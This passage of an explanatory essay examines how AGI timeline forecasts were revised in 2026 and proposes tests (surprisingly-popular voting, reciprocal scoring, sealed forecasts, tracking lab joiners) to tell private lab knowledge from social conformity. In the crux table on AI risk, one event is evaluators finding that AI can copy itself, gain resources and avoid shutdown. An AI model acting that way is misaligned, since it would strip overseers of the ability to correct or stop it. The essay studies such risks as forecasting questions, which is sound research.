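For Lifland this was a change of more than two years in 12 weeks. In August he had given even the automated coder, an easier milestone, only a 10% chance by June 2027. Forecasters should make large revisions after a result they thought very unlikely, but such a result also casts doubt on the model that failed to predict it. The authors reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong with their model.

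### Sceptics who changed their minds

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Amodei and Christiano, was a prominent doubter. For about a year and a half he had argued that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. Three days after the AI Futures Project's November post, he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), in which he expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly in 2027.

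He gave two main reasons. AI had advanced rapidly in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answers, and he came to think that AI research was similar enough for the same to happen there. He also concluded from METR's report that AI was already speeding up its own development. He kept his older argument, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he still called it "totally wrong" to think that a model like GPT-6 could automate all office work. His new forecast depends on AI automating AI research first and solving the remaining problems afterwards.

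Ege Erdil, who had argued that AGI would take several decades, also gives fairly early dates now. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put his median for full automation at 2040 and gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He remains much more doubtful than Kokotajlo, who gave more than 50%, but he does not dismiss the possibility of such AI within about two years.

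Some people who already expected fast progress have also concluded that they were too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts for software were much too conservative. As the title indicates, she had underestimated progress before, and someone who keeps making the same error can correct for it in advance. Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts shows that most forecasters have made this error recently.

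### Learning or following the crowd

Revisions look more like learning when forecasters tie them to particular evidence. The AI Futures Project does this well, but a stated reason may still justify a view the forecaster already held. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how much room the AI Futures Project's model leaves for judgement. The model has 33 parameters, and changing just one could move the forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have subconsciously chosen parameter values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. A reason is more convincing if the forecaster named it beforehand, for example by saying "I will move two years earlier if the time horizon reaches 12 hours by March".

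Revising a forecast in both directions also suggests that a forecaster is learning. Kokotajlo's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so he was not simply repeating an early date, and he publicly reported that events were moving more slowly than in his best-known scenario. But a whole group can change direction together. The Metaculus forecast also moved later in 2025, and both of Kokotajlo's main reasons for moving his dates later that year reached him through people he knew. Some revisions may reflect neither learning nor imitation. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compared their own views with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, gave a different answer after thinking about it more carefully, and wrote, "My views aren't that stable on reflection."

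The most suspicious feature of the November revisions is their timing. The AI Futures Project, Patel and Paul Christiano all published or announced very early dates within about a week. These forecasts were not independent. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay, and Patel interviewed Christiano that same week. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that many people in AI safety and related communities have "coalesced" around the view that superintelligence is imminent.

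The outside forecasters had also all just read the same important report, which would make them revise together even if they never spoke. The report gave them an estimate based on Anthropic's private data, and they moved towards dates that lab leaders had been giving for some time. Hassabis's date moved by only a year or so between May and October. This pattern would appear if insiders had seen the evidence earlier, but also if a belief had spread outward from the labs.

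Mowshowitz (2026) offers a third explanation in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to take the labs' public statements seriously, and he asks what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. His complaint follows from the rule that a rational forecast already accounts for the evidence the forecaster expects to see. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and is 80% sure that METR will report a doubling in speed. That report can raise her forecast to at most 37.5% (30 ÷ 80), even if the opposite finding would have reduced it to zero. A jump to 60% would mean that she had not expected the result as strongly as she claimed or had misjudged its importance.

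Mowshowitz nevertheless worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. Karthik Tadepalli went further than Mowshowitz. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but two weeks after the report he had grown steadily less comfortable with that position. He now thinks that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration, and that "people are updating too quickly". His change of mind is informative because he had the same report as the people around him but revised his view in the opposite direction.

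Outsiders can examine these revisions only because the forecasters published their dates, milestones and reasons, including the less flattering ones. There is no comparable record for frontier-lab staff.

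## Exchanges and tests that could separate knowledge from conviction

Where no record of revisions exists, researchers can bring together people who disagree and see whether either side changes its mind. If one side has good evidence and can explain it, a careful listener should move towards that side's view. The Forecasting Research Institute has arranged two such exchanges. Both dealt more with the dangers of AI than with when AGI will arrive, and the institute did not choose participants for their access to unreleased models.

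### Four months of argument

The first exchange was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The two groups were about equally accurate on short-term questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages in which participants refined their forecasts and reasons with a team. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons. They could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-run questions they paid people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

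The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups differed most over AI.

The superforecasters and AI experts also ended far apart on timelines. One question was when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and quickly learn an old video game. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median AI expert 2046. During the tournament, the spread of dates shrank by 38% among superforecasters and grew by 35% among AI experts. The superforecasters may have persuaded or imitated one another, but they did not adopt the experts' view. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two of them could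 have caused the growth in their spread.

The debate also involved less exchange than its length suggests. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, and another doubted that comment threads suited such complex subjects. A reader of the full report noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Another noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, so the two groups differed in community as well as expertise.

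Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the stalemate puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of their views on questions that would be resolved too late for wrong forecasts to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. However, someone who sincerely expects danger only after AGI arrives would forecast the same way.

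### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and closer contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and others in the Effective Altruism community recommended the 11 worried participants, all of them experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The two groups debated online and held about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

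The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Debate caused little of even this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring.

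Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives each group's median answers for five possible events by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: worried / sceptical | Chance of catastrophe if it happens: worried / sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
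| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% |

The first event was among the best cruxes for bringing the groups together, because the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger and the worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. Even so, learning whether it happened would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. By their answers, mathematics hardly mattered to either group, so even a result like the Riemann proof should have left their disagreement about catastrophe almost unchanged.

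For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The worried group would cut its estimate to 6% if the named safety researchers, who included Paul Christiano, became less worried, but the sceptics would not change theirs at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but conformity would produce the same answers. In either case, the 11 worried forecasts contain fewer than 11 independent judgements.

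People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe are not necessarily sceptical about AGI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The groups differed far more on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

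### What a stalemate implies

Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how little the arguments changed sceptics' estimates. To raise their estimate from 0.1% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 250 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it were not. The median sceptic's actual change corresponds to a factor of 1.2.

This counts against the view that the worried experts had strong evidence they could put into words. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* defended the worried group by arguing that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there can be no historical examples. Another replied that long theoretical arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's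 failure to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests it is too weak.

The sceptics may also have been stubborn. Scholars who work with their opponents often end in stalemate. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

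Debate is a much weaker test of secret evidence. Suppose an engineer has watched an unreleased model run a research project for a month but cannot talk about it. In a debate she can use only public arguments, which a colleague who has not seen the model could also make. Listeners might remain unconvinced by either of them, so they could not tell from the outcome whether the secret result existed.

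Knowledge can also be tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and cannot fully explain it. For example, an engineer may have a good sense of which of a model's faults more training will fix. Others would have to learn this through practice, because debate would not transfer it. If lab staff's predictions rest on such knowledge, researchers who spend a year training large models at a university should move towards the dates that lab staff predict, even if they never speak to anyone at a lab.

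In theory, people can agree even when some of them hold secret evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that rational people with the same starting beliefs cannot disagree once their current probabilities, and their rationality, are common knowledge. An outsider who fully trusted the engineer could adopt her probability without seeing her evidence. But people rarely start from the same beliefs, and an outsider cannot easily verify that an insider's stated probability is honest. If outsiders don't change their probabilities after hearing the insiders', they may have different starting beliefs or distrust the insiders' honesty or judgement.

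### The surprisingly popular answer

Some methods try to extract knowledge from a group without debate. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a method in which each person answers a question and then estimates what share of the others will give each answer. The organiser averages these estimates and chooses the answer that received a larger share of the votes than predicted.

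For example, researchers in one experiment asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also expected most people to say yes. The actual "yes" vote was lower than predicted, which made the correct answer, "no", the surprisingly popular one.

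Suppose 100 lab employees say whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and 70 say yes. Those 70 predict on average that 85% of their colleagues will say yes, and the other 30 predict 75%. The average across all 100 is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 75% = 82%, which leaves a predicted 18% for "no". Because "no" actually received 30%, more than predicted, the method chooses "no", although most employees said yes.

Across 490 questions, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It was especially useful where people shared a bias. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of being right when asked whether a painting worth $100,000 would sell for more than $30,000, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive paintings are rare, and a majority vote counted that same knowledge once for each person.

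The proof that the method works assumes that people start from the same common knowledge, receive separate private evidence, and know how the vote would split if each answer were true. A lab could easily violate these assumptions. If hiring and office talk would lead 85% of staff to say yes whether or not AGI was coming, the vote would contain no information about AGI. The result would depend only on how staff expected their colleagues to vote. The method would choose "yes" if they predicted 80% yes votes and "no" if they predicted 90%.

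Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found errors of this kind in the 2022 tournament, where the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. If believers in early AGI likewise overestimate how many people agree with them, the method will favour "no" even if those believers are right.

The method might do better across the whole field of AI, where a few people have seen private results and know that most have not. They could answer "yes" while correctly expecting to be outvoted. But "yes" could also be surprisingly popular without any private evidence if the number of believers had grown faster than people realised.

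### Paying people to predict other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring is the method that the tournament used to reward long-run forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recommend recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two independent teams. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team. The prize depends on the squared distance between the two numbers, and a smaller distance earns more:

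(forecast − other team's median)²

Suppose the five members of one team give AGI by 2030 chances of 10%, 20%, 30%, 35% and 60%, so their median is 30%. On the other team, someone who said 25% has a squared distance of 0.0025 from that median, and someone who said 60% has one of 0.09. The person who said 25% earns the larger reward, which can be calculated years before anyone knows whether AGI will arrive by 2030. If both teams expect each other to research the question carefully, the best way to predict the other team's median is to try to estimate the probability correctly.

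In a randomised experiment on questions with checkable answers, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a group with neither incentive. The method can therefore encourage careful work, at least among people who have no strong shared reason to give a particular answer.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for agreeing, whether or not their shared answer is true. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. If all three answer zero without doing any work, none can earn more by changing their answer. The researchers' remedy requires at least one person whom the others know to be diligent, and it assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same conclusion. Two teams from the same lab might work hard and still both say "2030" because each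 knows the company's view.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using secrets. If a lab employee believes that AGI by 2030 is 60% likely but expects an outside team's median to be 30%, she earns the most by answering 30%. To counter this, the researchers suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). A large team could therefore find an obscure article, but not a training result that no outsider can see.

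### Following people into and out of labs

A better test for private knowledge would record people's forecasts before they gain access to it. An independent institute could ask researchers with job offers from frontier labs for probabilities of AGI by several dates, and repeat the questions every six months. It would compare those who joined with similar researchers who stayed where they were, and compare people who left labs with similar researchers who remained. If joiners moved from 30% to 50% for AGI by 2032, while the comparison group moved from 30% to 42% in response to public news, joining would be associated with an extra eight percentage points.

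Surveying the same people twice also allows a smaller study. If their first and second answers correlate at 0.8, detecting a small difference by comparing changes would require only about 100 people in each group, instead of the 250 needed in a single survey.

The extra eight points would favour private knowledge if they appeared mainly among staff who saw training results, and if those staff also became more accurate on short-term questions. They would favour social influence if lawyers and recruiters without access to the results shifted just as much, or if people who left moved towards the views of their new colleagues. If new staff already gave much earlier dates than the comparison group when they arrived, and then changed their views no faster, selection would better explain the gap between the groups.

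The comparison could mislead because people don't change jobs at random. Someone may accept an offer because their timeline is already shortening, and it might have kept shortening at a university. Someone else may leave because a project failed, which is private evidence. The institute should record the reasons for each move, along with shareholdings and access. It should also keep questioning people who leave, since dropping them would remove many of the lab's doubters from the results.

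### Sealed forecasts of unpublished results

Lab staff could also make forecasts that stay secret until the results come out. An outside organisation would write questions about a lab's next models, such as their scores on particular tests, their time horizons, and whether a new training method will still work at a larger scale. Staff and skilled outsiders would give probabilities, to be compared with those from a simple rule that extends the public trend. The organisation would keep the answers sealed until a fixed date, so nobody could revise them or learn the lab's secrets from them.

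Private knowledge would be the natural explanation if staff beat both the outsiders and the trend, particularly on disappointing results and on differences between tests. Their lead should be largest for their own company and shrink for results further in the future. If the lead disappeared for results a year away, it would be a poor reason to trust their forecasts for 2030. Shared belief would be more likely if staff at several labs did no better than the trend and erred in the same optimistic direction.

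The organisation would need to learn every result, including those the company never publishes. Suppose a researcher gives each of 20 experiments an 80% chance of success, and ten succeed. Her average Brier score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time. If the company publishes the ten successes and only two of the failures, her score on the published results is 0.14, and she looks like a good forecaster. Staff can also make their predictions come true by working harder on the tests they were asked about, so some tests should remain unknown to them until the models are finished.

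### Forecasts before and after access

Outside evaluators already have access to some internal information at Anthropic and OpenAI, so this test would require little more than asking them for forecasts. They would estimate the probability of AGI before seeing any internal information, after a few days with the data, and again after several weeks among staff. If enough people qualified, the organisers could choose at random who went first. Those still waiting would also give forecasts, and any changes in them would show how much public news had shifted opinion over the same period.

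If evaluators' forecasts moved towards insiders' dates after a few days with the data, while the forecasts of those still waiting to see it did not, that would favour private knowledge. The case would be stronger if evaluators who started with late dates also moved, and if evaluators separately named the same results as their reason. If forecasts barely changed until evaluators had spent weeks with staff, social influence would be a better explanation, although some data may take weeks to understand.

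If evaluators' forecasts did not change after they saw the lab's private data, they might already have guessed what it contained. To check this, they should also predict the data before they see it. The lab could distort the test by showing only its most impressive results, so an independent person should choose which data evaluators see. Evaluators who hope to be invited back may also avoid contradicting the lab, so the organisers should keep individual forecasts from it.

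The evaluators' later accuracy would also matter, because access to secrets doesn't guarantee good forecasts. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* repeats a claim by the Good Judgment Project, the research group that identified the first superforecasters. The project said its best forecasts of world events were about 34% more accurate than those of a prediction market where US intelligence analysts with access to classified information traded. The two groups also combined their members' views differently, so the comparison doesn't show that the classified information was worthless.

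### A checklist for a single prediction

Most readers will see AGI predictions one at a time, in an interview or a post, without any of these tests. They can still ask a few questions.

1. What exactly would count as AGI, by what date, and with what probability?
2. What has this person seen that the public has not, and has the lab published it since?
3. Did they hold the same view before they had access?
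4. Which parts of the forecast come from their own work, and which from people they trust?
5. How likely would they be to say this if it were false, given their job, shares and friends?
6. Have their earlier forecasts beaten a simple extension of the trend, including when progress was disappointing?
7. What result within the next year would make them move the date later?
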